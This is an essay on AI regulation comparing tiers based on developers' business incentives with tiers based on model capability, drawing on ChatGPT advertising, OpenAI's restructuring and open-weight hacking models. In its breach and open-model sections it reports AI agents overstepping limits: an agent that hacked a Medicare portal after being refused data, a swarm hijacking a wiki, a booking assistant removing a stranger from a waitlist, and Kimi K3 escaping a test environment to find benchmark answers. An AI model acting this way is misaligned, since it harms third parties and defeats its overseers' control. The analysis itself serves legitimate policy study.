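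Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes the selection system's own custom language model, which works out what the user wants over several messages, runs the auctions and serves the adverts. The adverts therefore depend on the conversation, though OpenAI promises that they do not affect ChatGPT's replies.

Outside evidence supports the part of the promise that people can see. In August 2026 Emma Lurie and three colleagues published an audit of real ChatGPT adverts. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they created 91 simulated accounts for people of different incomes and ethnic groups, held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 adverts from 191 advertisers. The adverts were clearly separate from the text of the answers. Search Engine Land reports that in a study by SE Ranking,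 which sells search-marketing software, every advert appeared below the answer.

Lurie and colleagues also found that accounts representing poorer people saw more adverts. The odds of seeing one fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of household income, so if one person had a 10% chance, someone whose household earned $30,000 more would have a chance of about 6%. The researchers could not explain the pattern. It might come from how advertisers choose their audience or from differences in what the simulated people talked about, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI set out to target poorer users.

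Keeping adverts in a separate box doesn't prove that the answer above the box is neutral. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* offers some indirect evidence that it is, since the answer cited the advertiser as a source in 3.63% of placements. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* compares this with 11.53% in Google's AI Mode.

These figures are consistent with OpenAI's promise but don't test it. Nobody can tell whether 3.63% is high or low without knowing how often ChatGPT would cite the same companies if they had not paid. An answer could also favour an advertiser without citing it, for example by leaving out a rival.

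*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users can't check whether OpenAI has tilted ChatGPT's answers, because they have no access to its training data or to the later training that refines a model. A single user can't tell from one answer, but researchers could learn a good deal by comparing many. OpenAI lets people on the free plan turn adverts off in exchange for fewer messages, so a researcher could ask the same 200 questions about meal kits on free accounts with adverts and free accounts without them. If ChatGPT recommended an advertiser 40 times in the first group and 20 times in the second, OpenAI's promise that adverts don't influence answers would look doubtful.

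This comparison would miss a bias that came from training, since both groups would be using the same biased model. To find it, researchers would have to ask a company's models the same questions before and after it began advertising and see whether the answers changed. No result from either test appears to be public, so the promise remains credible but unverified.

OpenAI's promise rules out an advertiser buying a better mention, but not a model that prolongs conversations so that OpenAI can show more adverts. OpenAI also says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user, but counting the advertisers cited in its answers can't show whether it does.

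OpenAI has already relaxed one of its other limits. When it began the test in February, it said that adverts could not appear near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health or politics. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August the company was allowing some health and finance adverts and had changed its advertising rules four times since March. SE Ranking found adverts on 28.69% of healthcare questions in ChatGPT, compared with 2.64% in Google's AI Mode. OpenAI broke no promise, because it had described the limit as part of the test and said it would expand as its safeguards matured, but the change shows how quickly a voluntary rule can change once money depends on it. OpenAI puts the independence of answers in a different category, saying it "will always remain true".

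### Adverts from somebody else

A chatbot can also pass on adverts that its developer neither sold nor knows about. AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, often call outside tools through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. An agent looking for a kettle might ask a shopping tool for suggestions and receive a list that includes items on which the tool's operator earns a commission. The user sees the agent's answer but not the list behind it.

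Such adverts are still rare. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) searched 101,363 openly accessible tool servers in November 2026 and found signs of advertising on 579 of them (0.57%). The true share may be higher, because the researchers could not examine servers that require a login.

Where adverts did appear, the agent had little chance of recognising them, because only 9.3% of the 6,499 were explicitly labelled as sponsored and about two-thirds of the links hid their destination. Pouryousef and colleagues did not measure how agents handled these adverts, but they cite earlier experiments in which sponsored tags, position in a list and promotional wording changed which products agents chose.

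At least half of the adverts whose source the researchers examined came from the operators of the tools. Users could therefore receive paid recommendations that look like neutral advice even if the agent's developer earned all its revenue from subscriptions.

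## What each kind of tier fails to catch

Much AI harm, such as a criminal's attack on a hospital's computers, earns the developer nothing, so a tier based only on incentives will miss such cases. A tier based only on capability will miss other harms, such as a hidden commission in a shopping tool, which exists because somebody profits from it.

### Four routes to harm

| Route | Example | What the developer's incentives change |
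|---|---|---|
| Misuse by outsiders | A criminal uses a model to write malicious software | Only the safeguards, and nothing once anyone can download the model |
| Theft or leak | A spy copies a model from the developer's servers | Only the security before the theft |
| Accident | An AI agent breaks into a system nobody told it to enter | Only the safeguards, such as testing and monitoring |
| Self-interested conduct | A companion app pleads with users to stay | The danger itself |

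Safeguards stop a model's abilities from doing harm, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests, blocking suspicious accounts or confining an agent to a test environment. A developer under commercial pressure may spend too little on them, but that pressure doesn't give the model its ability to do damage. When the developer itself does the harm, it usually does so for gain, so removing the gain would remove much of the danger.

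A company that wants to be safe may still have too little incentive to prevent theft of its model. A thief needs only the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, to run it on other computers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to secure the weights in 11 published company policies, as one would expect, since a theft hurts the company too. But suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $10 billion, and a security upgrade would make it one percentage point less likely. The upgrade is worth $10 million to the developer and $110 million to society. If it costs $50 million, a developer that counts only its own losses won't buy it, whether it earns its money from subscriptions or adverts. A university lab with no sales to protect would have even less financial reason to pay.

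A company can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the model, by training its own model on the outputs. This is called distillation. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of training its Kimi K3 model this way on Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3 did well on general tests but much worse at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Fable's outputs would contain few examples of that skill. If both the accusation and the explanation are right, Anthropic's safeguards also limited K3's hacking ability.

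### Dangerous software in well-meaning hands

A dual-use capability can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. The best-known example in AI comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American firm that looks for treatments for rare and communicable diseases. Conference organisers asked the firm to speak about how criminals or governments might misuse drug-design software. Its model normally steered away from toxic substances, but for the talk its scientists made it seek them out.

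Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the model proposed 40,000 substances in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. They included known chemical weapons and many new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than an existing nerve agent. The scientists did not make or test any of them. They published a warning in 2022 and briefed the White House.

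A regulator who sorted firms by incentive would have put this one in the lowest tier, because it sold no adverts, had no users to manipulate and had nothing to gain from anyone being poisoned. The danger was that someone else could use its software to do harm.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, doubts that the case shows much about real weapons. She says past weapons programmes have repeatedly found that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice, and she thinks regulation could be premature without better evidence. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, takes the experiment to show only how easily someone can redirect such a model, not that the particular molecules were toxic. That ease is enough to count against a tier that looks only at incentives, but it is weak evidence of how likely an attack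 is, since an attacker would still have to make the substance.

The scientists' good intentions did help, because they stopped early and kept the operational details to themselves. But their restraint protects the public only while they control the software, and others can build similar tools. They also proposed measures that don't rely on anyone's motives, such as checking users' credentials before giving them access and limiting how many molecules each person can generate. These are capability duties, and they would make as much sense for a charity as for a company.

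The case is also a problem for existing capability tiers. A few hours on an old desktop computer is far below any compute threshold, so only a trigger based on tests for specific dangerous abilities would have caught this model.

### Models that anyone can modify

A firm with good intentions can act on them while its model stays on its own servers, but it gives up most of that power if it publishes the weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) notes that the developer is then less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards.

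It also has little control over what others turn the model into. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) explain in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that people who modify someone else's model can raise its risk by making it more capable or by weakening its safety features. They may do either without meaning to. For example, a hospital supplier might improve a model's knowledge of chemistry for medical use and also make it more useful to a poisoner.

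An incentive tier works badly when other people modify a model after its release. They range from individuals to large corporations all over the world, and a regulator would have to judge the incentives of each one. The original developer's incentives no longer affect the copies already in use. Williams and colleagues expect that governments will need to make the original developers reduce the risk of later modification, although those developers cannot predict every change. Developers can decide what a model learns before release, but they can hardly supervise the thousands of people who might modify it afterwards.

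Kimi K3 shows how much hacking ability an open-weight release can give its users. The British and American government institutes that test AI models evaluated it in July 2026, shortly before its weights were due to be released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result shows a danger to small and poorly protected organisations more than to banks.

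Moonshot still has a fair argument for publishing its weights. It says that open models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention. But a model that finds flaws for owners to repair can also find them for attackers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that another Chinese company, Z.ai, rewarded its model in training for finding security flaws. The model also became better at exploiting them, and Z.ai delayed publishing the weights.

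### A breach nobody wanted

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent inside OpenAI that was researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data there, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised and said its models had acted without authorisation during internal training and evaluation.

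An incentive tier would probably not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI earned nothing from it, and it led to a government taskforce and strengthened the case for an Australian AI law. The agent was not on sale, so it had no customers to exploit and no adverts to show. It also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. A capability tier would have covered the agent only if the tier's duties began before release, during training and testing.

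The problem is also not limited to one company or business model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August and found a benchmark's answers online.

Incentives may have affected what happened after the Medicare breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but did not email the Australian agency until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The agency then took a day and a half to notice the email. In another case, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Any company has a commercial reason to delay bad news, and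 the delay leaves victims exposed for longer. The natural remedy is a reporting deadline, which can apply to every developer of such agents, however it earns its money.

Tiers based on incentives can also miss harm to people other than the user. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. It removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval and could not undo the removal. The argument for incentive tiers concentrates on developers who profit at their users' expense, but here the assistant was in a sense serving its user, and a stranger lost out. A developer whose interests matched its customers' perfectly could still sell an assistant that did this.

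### Harm from weak models

Capability tiers, by contrast, miss manipulative chatbots built on smaller models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models recognises "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk, including manipulation over a long conversation that people can't reasonably detect. Goutbeek points out that the duties tied to this risk apply only to models above the compute threshold, but that the qualities that make people attached to a chatbot don't depend on scale. Companion apps also fall outside the AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

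He notes that older, less capable chatbots fostered intense attachment before today's leading models existed, citing a 2023 news report about a Belgian man who died by suicide after exchanges with a chatbot. A single case can't establish what the chatbot contributed, but it shows that people were confiding in chatbots far less capable than current ones.

He has better evidence that design matters. In a randomised trial with 3,532 participants, chatbots that behaved as if they wanted a relationship made people more attached to them. Participants assigned to more frequent AI use reported no measurable improvement in well-being, but they wanted to use it more. He also reports that the average Character.ai user spends 93 minutes a day in conversation, nearly eight times the length of an average ChatGPT session. That exaggerates the gap because it compares a whole day's use with a single session.

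People do not always prefer the more capable model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in 2025, users who had grown attached to the old one protested, and the company restored it within days. GPT-4o was itself capable, and may well have been above the European threshold. But a capability tier would have treated its replacement as more dangerous, even though GPT-4o was the model users were attached to.

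Deception doesn't need a large model any more than attachment does, since the disinformation that El and Zou measured came from a small one.

A defender of capability tiers could answer that attachment to a chatbot, however sad, is not the sort of catastrophe that tiers exist to prevent. Whether that is right depends on the size of the expected harm. Suppose a companion app does $50 worth of harm to each of 10 million users, or $500 million in total. A model with a 0.01% chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe has the same expected harm. If a tier is a category of expected harm, as Caputo and colleagues define it, both belong in a high tier, although they need very different precautions. For example, testing the companion app for its ability to help build weapons would waste money.

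Another answer is to widen the definition of capability to include whether a model *can* make people dependent on it. This would catch the companion app, but it would also catch nearly every other chatbot, because the ability to be warm and agreeable is common. The harmful product differs because its developer has used that ability to keep customers. Testing the finished product for manipulative behaviour would be more informative, but the tier would then depend on the developer's conduct rather than the model's capability.

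Capability may still make this kind of harm worse. Goutbeek cites experiments in which a conversation with AI moved voters' preferences by two or three points, about four times the effect of traditional advertising. Studies have so far found little effect on real elections, perhaps because nobody has yet optimised these systems to sway elections. The combination of a persuasive model and a developer with something to sell is more worrying than either alone.

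### Whether incentives decide the safeguards

Supporters of incentive tiers have a good reply to the drug-discovery case. They can say that even if the danger starts with what a model can do, incentives determine how much a firm spends on containing it and how fast the firm moves. A developer that fears losing customers to a rival will cut tests short. In such a race, each firm gains by moving before the others, even if all would prefer to go more slowly.

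A rough formula shows how far the reply goes:

remaining danger = danger without safeguards × share that the safeguards fail to stop

If a powerful model has a danger of 100 and its safeguards stop 95% of it, the remaining danger is 5. If competition wears the safeguards down until they stop only 80%, the remaining danger rises to 20. A weak model with a danger of 2 and no safeguards stays at 2. So the reply is right that incentives can matter a great deal, but here they quadruple the remaining danger only because the model was dangerous to begin with. The formula leaves out that racing brings dangerous models into existence sooner, which gives everyone else less time to prepare.

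There is good evidence that racing affects what firms promise. Anthropic's original safety policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reports that one of its executives said unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some companies had cited their competitors.

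Anthropic argues in its policy document, which PC Gamer quotes, that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new policy also provides for published risk reports and outside reviews of them, and dropping a promise to pause does not necessarily make any model less safe. But the change shows that a firm's commitments can depend on what its rivals do, whatever its own intentions.

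The same dependence affects everyday safeguards. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their safety frameworks that they consider how risky a model is compared with competitors' models. A company might therefore weaken its protections once a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones.

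Suppose three firms block requests for help with cyberattacks, and a fourth releases an equally capable model without such blocks. Attackers will use the fourth model, so each of the other firms can reasonably argue that its own blocks now annoy customers while preventing few attacks. If all three remove their blocks, everyone is less protected, and the fourth firm would achieve little by repairing its model later, because attackers could use the other three.

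All this supports the claim that incentives matter, but firms face pressure to race and to release early whatever their business model. Meta, which relies on advertising, and Anthropic, which doesn't, are among the four companies that weakened their pause pledges. The safety grades don't follow business models either. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Meta came fourth, ahead of xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which all failed. A tier for advertising-funded developers would have included Meta and Google but left out DeepSeek and Mistral. Nine firms are too few to prove that business models make no difference to safety, but if advertising mainly determined how much a firm spent on safeguards, the grades ought to follow business models more closely.

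The grades can also change faster than business models usually do. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between the winter and summer editions of the index.

Moonshot also chose the safeguards for its next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026 with the weights to follow by 4 November. It had removed cyberattack material from the training data and the reinforcement learning exercises, while keeping general coding skills. It said it aimed not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability."

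A similar version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while the released model solved 81% and K3 had solved 33.3%. The cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model from DeepSeek already scored 85.7%, so Moonshot's restraint lowered the best score available to an attacker using open models by less than five points. The decision kept Moonshot from making matters worse, as it said it wanted, but did not make open models safe.

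The company's business model can't explain the change, since it had released K3 only three months earlier with safeguards that did little to prevent hacking. Scrutiny had increased since then. The British and American institutes had published their evaluation, the escape from the test environment had drawn attention, and the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned chips. China had also proposed export controls on AI hacking tools, but only about a week before the release, probably too late to have shaped the training. This doesn't prove why Moonshot acted, but public tests of what a model can do may give its developer a reason to be careful.

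The cuts also removed little that Moonshot's paying customers wanted. K3.1 Pro still scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Stopping development, by contrast, could lose a company its place in the market. Firms seem willing to accept safeguards that do little harm to their business, but reluctant to keep more damaging ones that their rivals don't share, much as the theory of racing predicts.

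A law can change that calculation by imposing the expensive safeguards on all competitors at once, at least in the countries that adopt it. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. Such a law needs to cover the firms close enough to the frontier to be racing, and the way to find them is to look at what their models can do.

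## Developers that change how they earn money

A developer can change how it earns money overnight while keeping the same staff, model and users. It may rely on subscriptions in January and sell adverts in February. If its risk tier depends on its source of income, the tier is wrong from the day of the change until somebody corrects it. OpenAI is the best documented case because it announced and dated most of its changes.

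### How OpenAI came to sell adverts

OpenAI started on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company. OpenAI (2015) described its work as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and said this would let its researchers concentrate on doing good. Donors, including Elon Musk and Amazon Web Services, pledged $1 billion. The company expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in its first few years.

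By 11 March 2019, OpenAI had decided that it needed billions of dollars, mostly for computing and staff, and had set up a "capped-profit" arm that could take investors' money (OpenAI, 2019). First-round investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI's non-profit would own anything above that. For example, if a $10 million investment grew to $1.5 billion, the investor could receive up to $1 billion and the other $500 million would go to the non-profit.

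As safeguards, the 2019 plan allowed only a minority of the board to hold a financial stake, and only members without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The company said it was concentrating on technology, not commercial products, and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after building safe artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can. It began selling access to its models 15 months later, in June 2020, and ChatGPT subscriptions in February 2023.

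OpenAI next began to abandon the cap. The Economist reported in 2023 that the company had changed its rules so that the cap would rise over time. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a more drastic change, in which an ordinary public benefit corporation would operate alongside an entirely separate charity. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the plan, notes that the charity would have had no explicit connection to AI safety. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, had a say because they supervise charities, and nearly a year of talks with them changed the outcome.

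OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received a stake that its chair valued at about $130 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). OpenAI's *Our structure* puts that stake at 26% and explains that all shareholders now hold the same ordinary stock, so their returns are no longer capped.

OpenAI turned to advertising last. In a May 2024 talk quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go*, Sam Altman called it "a last resort for us for a business model". He also said that adverts "somewhat fundamentally misalign" users' incentives with the company's, according to Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026). This is close to the argument for incentive tiers, and Altman heads a firm they would cover. He had never promised to do without adverts, and he later softened his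 view, praising Instagram's adverts and saying OpenAI could probably find "some cool ad product" that left users better off, as Search Engine Land records.

Money seems to explain the timing. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights links the reversal to a $14 billion loss that internal documents projected for 2026. Altman paused the advertising work on 2 December 2025 as part of an internal "code red", PPC Land reports, but OpenAI announced its plans on 16 January 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) described them as a major shift ahead of a possible stock market listing. The first adverts appeared on 9 February.

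OpenAI also changed how it charged for adverts in ChatGPT. At launch, it charged $60 per thousand showings. Ten weeks later, some advertisers were paying as little as $25, and OpenAI had begun to sell clicks at $3 to $5 each, according to Digiday's *OpenAI turns on cost-per-click ads inside ChatGPT*. An advert sold by the click earns OpenAI nothing unless someone clicks it. At $3 a click, one viewer in 120 must click for the advert to earn as much as one sold at $25 per thousand showings.

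Users would have seen no difference, but OpenAI now had a reason to care what they did after seeing an advert. Battelle (2026), in *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale*, expects this to reshape ChatGPT, because advertisers can now compare it with Google and Meta, and OpenAI will have to modify it if its adverts perform worse. He bases this forecast on the history of other companies. By the end of August, though, OpenAI reported that most campaigns paid for clicks or optimised for outcomes such as purchases.

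Adverts in ChatGPT are now common. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. According to Search Engine Land, the SE Ranking study found adverts with 25.94% of more than 50,000 commercial questions, compared with the 29.45% the firm had found earlier in Google's AI Mode. The share across all conversations is presumably much lower, since people also use ChatGPT for things like homework and debugging.

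### Google, WhatsApp, Anthropic and Wikipedia

Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, warned about advertising in 1998, while they were students at Stanford. In the appendix to a paper on their search engine, they wrote that its top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers, and that a search engine that took money from phone companies would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. Google began selling adverts through its AdWords system two years later.

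WhatsApp, a messaging company, went without adverts for much longer. In 2012 it published a blog post explaining why it sold none, and for a time it charged some users about a dollar a year instead. Facebook agreed to buy it in 2014. WhatsApp dropped the fee in January 2016 and in August of that year changed its terms so that Facebook could use WhatsApp data to target adverts on Facebook. WhatsApp itself began showing adverts only in June 2025, in a tab separate from private messages.

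A regulator would have found it hard to say when WhatsApp's incentives changed. A rule triggered by the company's sale would have applied eleven years before WhatsApp showed its first advert, while a rule triggered by that advert would have missed nine years in which WhatsApp's data helped to sell adverts on another service.

Anthropic may also change how it earns money. In February 2026 it pledged to keep adverts out of Claude, but the same post said that it might revisit the decision and would explain why if it did. That month it also gave up its commitment to pause development. It has since filed for a stock market listing. New shareholders may press for the advertising revenue it has chosen to forgo, and users cannot enforce a pledge made in an ordinary blog post.

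A listing also makes it easier to see when a company changes how it earns money. Listed American companies must publish accounts every quarter and describe where their revenue comes from, so a regulator could follow Anthropic's business more closely after its listing.

Some organisations keep the same source of income. Wikipedia has carried no paid adverts since it opened in 2001 and is funded mainly by donations. In 2002, volunteers on its Spanish edition who feared that adverts were coming left and set up a rival encyclopedia with the same freely licensed text. Few companies have customers who can leave and legally copy the product. Wikipedia is also a charity with low running costs, whereas each chatbot answer costs money, so it is weak evidence that an AI company could go as long without adverts.

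Developers can also move away from advertising, as Perplexity did. These examples can't tell us how often developers switch, because people write about the ones that change and not the ones that stay the same. OpenAI switched to adverts less than two years after a leader spoke against them, and WhatsApp did so after thirteen years, so a rule can't rely on predicting when a developer will switch.

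### Eleven months in the old tier

Suppose a regulator sets each developer's tier once a year, on 1 January, according to how the developer earns money on that day. ChatGPT had no adverts on 1 January 2026, so its developer would have stayed in the lower tier until 1 January 2027, 326 days after the first advert.

ChatGPT's advertising passed $100 million in annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) within six weeks and $1 billion by the end of August. Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reported in May that advertisers in the United States could reach people who had not logged in. Throughout this period, the regulator's list would still have shown ChatGPT as a service without adverts.

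An annual review would be late by six months on average if firms switched on random dates, but firms choose their dates. If the review took place every 1 January, a firm that started selling adverts on 2 January would have 364 days in the lower tier. A firm that removed its adverts every 31 December and restored them two days later could stay in that tier permanently. The regulator can prevent this by asking whether the firm sold any adverts during the past year, though firms could still gain almost a year in the lower tier by starting to sell adverts just after a review.

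American laws on frontier models already contain a delay of this sort. California's revenue test looks at the previous calendar year, so a developer that passes $500 million in March doesn't take on the heaviest duties until the following January at the earliest. The delay is tolerable in a test meant to spare small firms, since growth seldom changes a company's conduct overnight. It is harder to accept in a test based on incentives, because a developer that starts selling adverts gains paying customers with interests of their own.

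### What the remedies would have done

The obvious remedies are more frequent reviews, reclassification when the change happens, advance notice, and prior approval. Each would have given a different date in OpenAI's case. The dates for notice and approval assume the company had given notice or applied for approval on 16 January 2026, the day it announced its plans.

| Rule | When the stricter tier would have applied | Adverts before that date? |
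|---|---|---|
| Review every January | 1 January 2027 | Yes, for 326 days |
| Review every quarter | 1 April 2026 | Yes, for 51 days |
| Reclassification on the event | 9 February 2026 | No |
| Notice of 90 days | 16 April 2026 | No |
| Approval, if it took as long as the restructuring talks | About the end of 2026 | No |

Reclassifying developers when they change how they earn money seems the best option, but the law has to define when that change happens. OpenAI called its adverts in ChatGPT a test in February and a pilot as late as May, when they were already earning far more than most pilots do. A law that exempted pilots would have exempted ChatGPT for at least three months. The first payment from a third party would be a clearer trigger.

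The firm also needs time to comply. If the duties include testing a chatbot for manipulation, no company can start and finish the tests on the day the first advert appears. A 90-day grace period after the first advert in ChatGPT would have run until 10 May. By then, OpenAI had changed to selling clicks and opened a self-service system for advertisers (OpenAI, *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026).

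A duty to notify deals with this by making preparation happen before the change. OpenAI did give 24 days' public notice. Europe's AI Act has a similar duty based on capability. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the compute threshold, or after the developer knows that the model will.

Notice would also let a regulator record how the chatbot answers before anyone pays to influence it. Nobody can collect those answers once the adverts have started, and without that record a bias from training would be hard to detect. Ninety days is long enough to ask the model several thousand questions about loans, flights and medicines and store the replies.

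Requiring notice would make it harder for companies to launch by surprise. To keep its launch date of 9 February, OpenAI would have had to give notice by 11 November 2025, three weeks before Altman stopped the work. Companies with unsettled plans might give notice early and often as a precaution, until regulators could no longer tell which notices mattered. Having notices expire after, say, six months would limit this.

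#### Promises and charters

Binding commitments aim to prevent the change instead of reacting to it. OpenAI's record shows how voluntary commitments can weaken. In January, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out five principles. Under the heading "long-term value" it promised, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." When OpenAI restated the principles on 9 February, the paragraph under that heading was about adverts that help people find products. The sentence about time did not appear there or in the closing list of things that would always remain true.

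The February post omits the promise but doesn't withdraw it, and the omission may be an editing mistake. Still, a user or regulator who wanted to hold the company to the promise would now have to argue that it still applies. A Delaware company can't drop a clause from its legal charter this way, because it has to hold a vote and file a document with the state to remove one.

The clause would have prevented advertising only if it specifically ruled out payment from third parties. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and the January announcement presented advertising as a way to serve that mission by paying for wider access. Directors with a duty to the mission could therefore have approved adverts in good faith. The company had no evident reason to adopt a clause against third-party payment.

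The agreements with the attorneys general had more force. According to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, the main terms in Delaware give the Foundation sole power to appoint and remove the company's directors, require the company to put public safety and security ahead of shareholders' interests, and give the attorney general advance notice of major changes in governance. California's agreement requires 21 days' notice of changes in mission or control, according to AI CERTs, a firm that sells training courses. The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a new product, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

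OpenAI announced its adverts 80 days after the restructuring. The adverts did not change the company's mission or who controlled it, so a duty to report governance changes would not by itself have covered them. The safety committee might have had the power to intervene if it regarded adverts as a safety matter.

Critics doubt that the Foundation would restrain the company in any case. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that its control is "illusory", because no one has seen the non-profit impose its values on the business. Under OpenAI's published structure, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, and one of the seven was due to leave that board within a year. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked about safeguards for the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI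 just cut a deal with California* (2025).

The critics have a point about the directors, but the attorneys general did achieve something. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate the charity from the business, yet in October 2025 the charity still controlled the business. OpenAI dropped the promises it could change alone, such as the cap on profits, but mostly kept its promise of charity control, which it needed both attorneys general's consent to change.

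This remedy applies to few developers, though. The two officials had leverage over OpenAI because it began as a charity and wanted to change its structure. They could not have demanded a year of talks before Google sold its first advert, because Google was a company from the start. They can sue an ordinary company that harms consumers, as the states sued Meta, but generally only after the harm has happened.

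#### Asking permission first

Prior approval could follow the model of banking. American regulators commonly require a newly licensed bank to get their agreement before it departs significantly from its business plan, because the plan was part of the case for licensing it. A similar rule for AI would have let a regulator set conditions before OpenAI showed its first advert. For example, the regulator could have required OpenAI to keep adverts away from medical questions until it had shown that they did no harm there.

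If OpenAI had needed approval before putting adverts in ChatGPT, a slow decision would have delayed them for roughly as long as an annual review would have left ChatGPT in the lower tier after they appeared. Users of the free version would have borne part of the burden of that delay if OpenAI had responded by tightening their usage limits.

Prior approval would also favour firms that changed early. Google and Meta already sell adverts, so a rule about changes would not affect them, but a newcomer would need permission to compete with them. Approval could also rest on misleading information. When the European Commission reviewed Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, Facebook said it could not reliably match accounts on the two services. Two years later it began to do so. The Commission fined Facebook €110 million in 2017 for supplying misleading information, but left the purchase in place.

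Requiring approval therefore seems excessive when a developer first shows a labelled advert under a recipe. It makes more sense when a developer starts taking payment for a place inside an answer, the change with the strongest evidence against it.

However a firm enters the stricter tier, leaving should take longer than entering. If a developer could leave the day after it stopped selling adverts, it could suspend them whenever an inspection was due. A year without third-party payment would be a reasonable test, and a firm such as Perplexity would pass it easily.

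### Capabilities change as well

A defender of incentive tiers can reply that capabilities also change, often faster than incentives, so none of this counts against incentives in particular. The score of Moonshot's models on the company's own hacking test more than doubled between two releases about three months apart. A regulator that tested models every January would have tested neither of them in 2026. OpenAI didn't put an advert in ChatGPT until more than three years after launching it.

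The reply is right about speed. Any tier goes out of date if a regulator assigns it on a fixed schedule, which is why the AI Act's duty to notify is triggered by the model rather than by a yearly deadline. The two kinds of change differ in other ways.

A change in how a developer earns money can be easier for outsiders to see than a change in what its system can do. Millions of people could see ChatGPT's first advert on the day it appeared, and a journalist could report it without OpenAI's help. Nobody can see a new ability to find security flaws until somebody tests for it, and at first only the developer can do that. However, only the advert's existence was public. The change to selling clicks came to light through a report on 15 April by The Information, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans New Pricing for ChatGPT Ads* (2026) picked up, and then through screenshots that somebody passed to Digiday.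 OpenAI announced the change on 5 May, two weeks after it began selling clicks.

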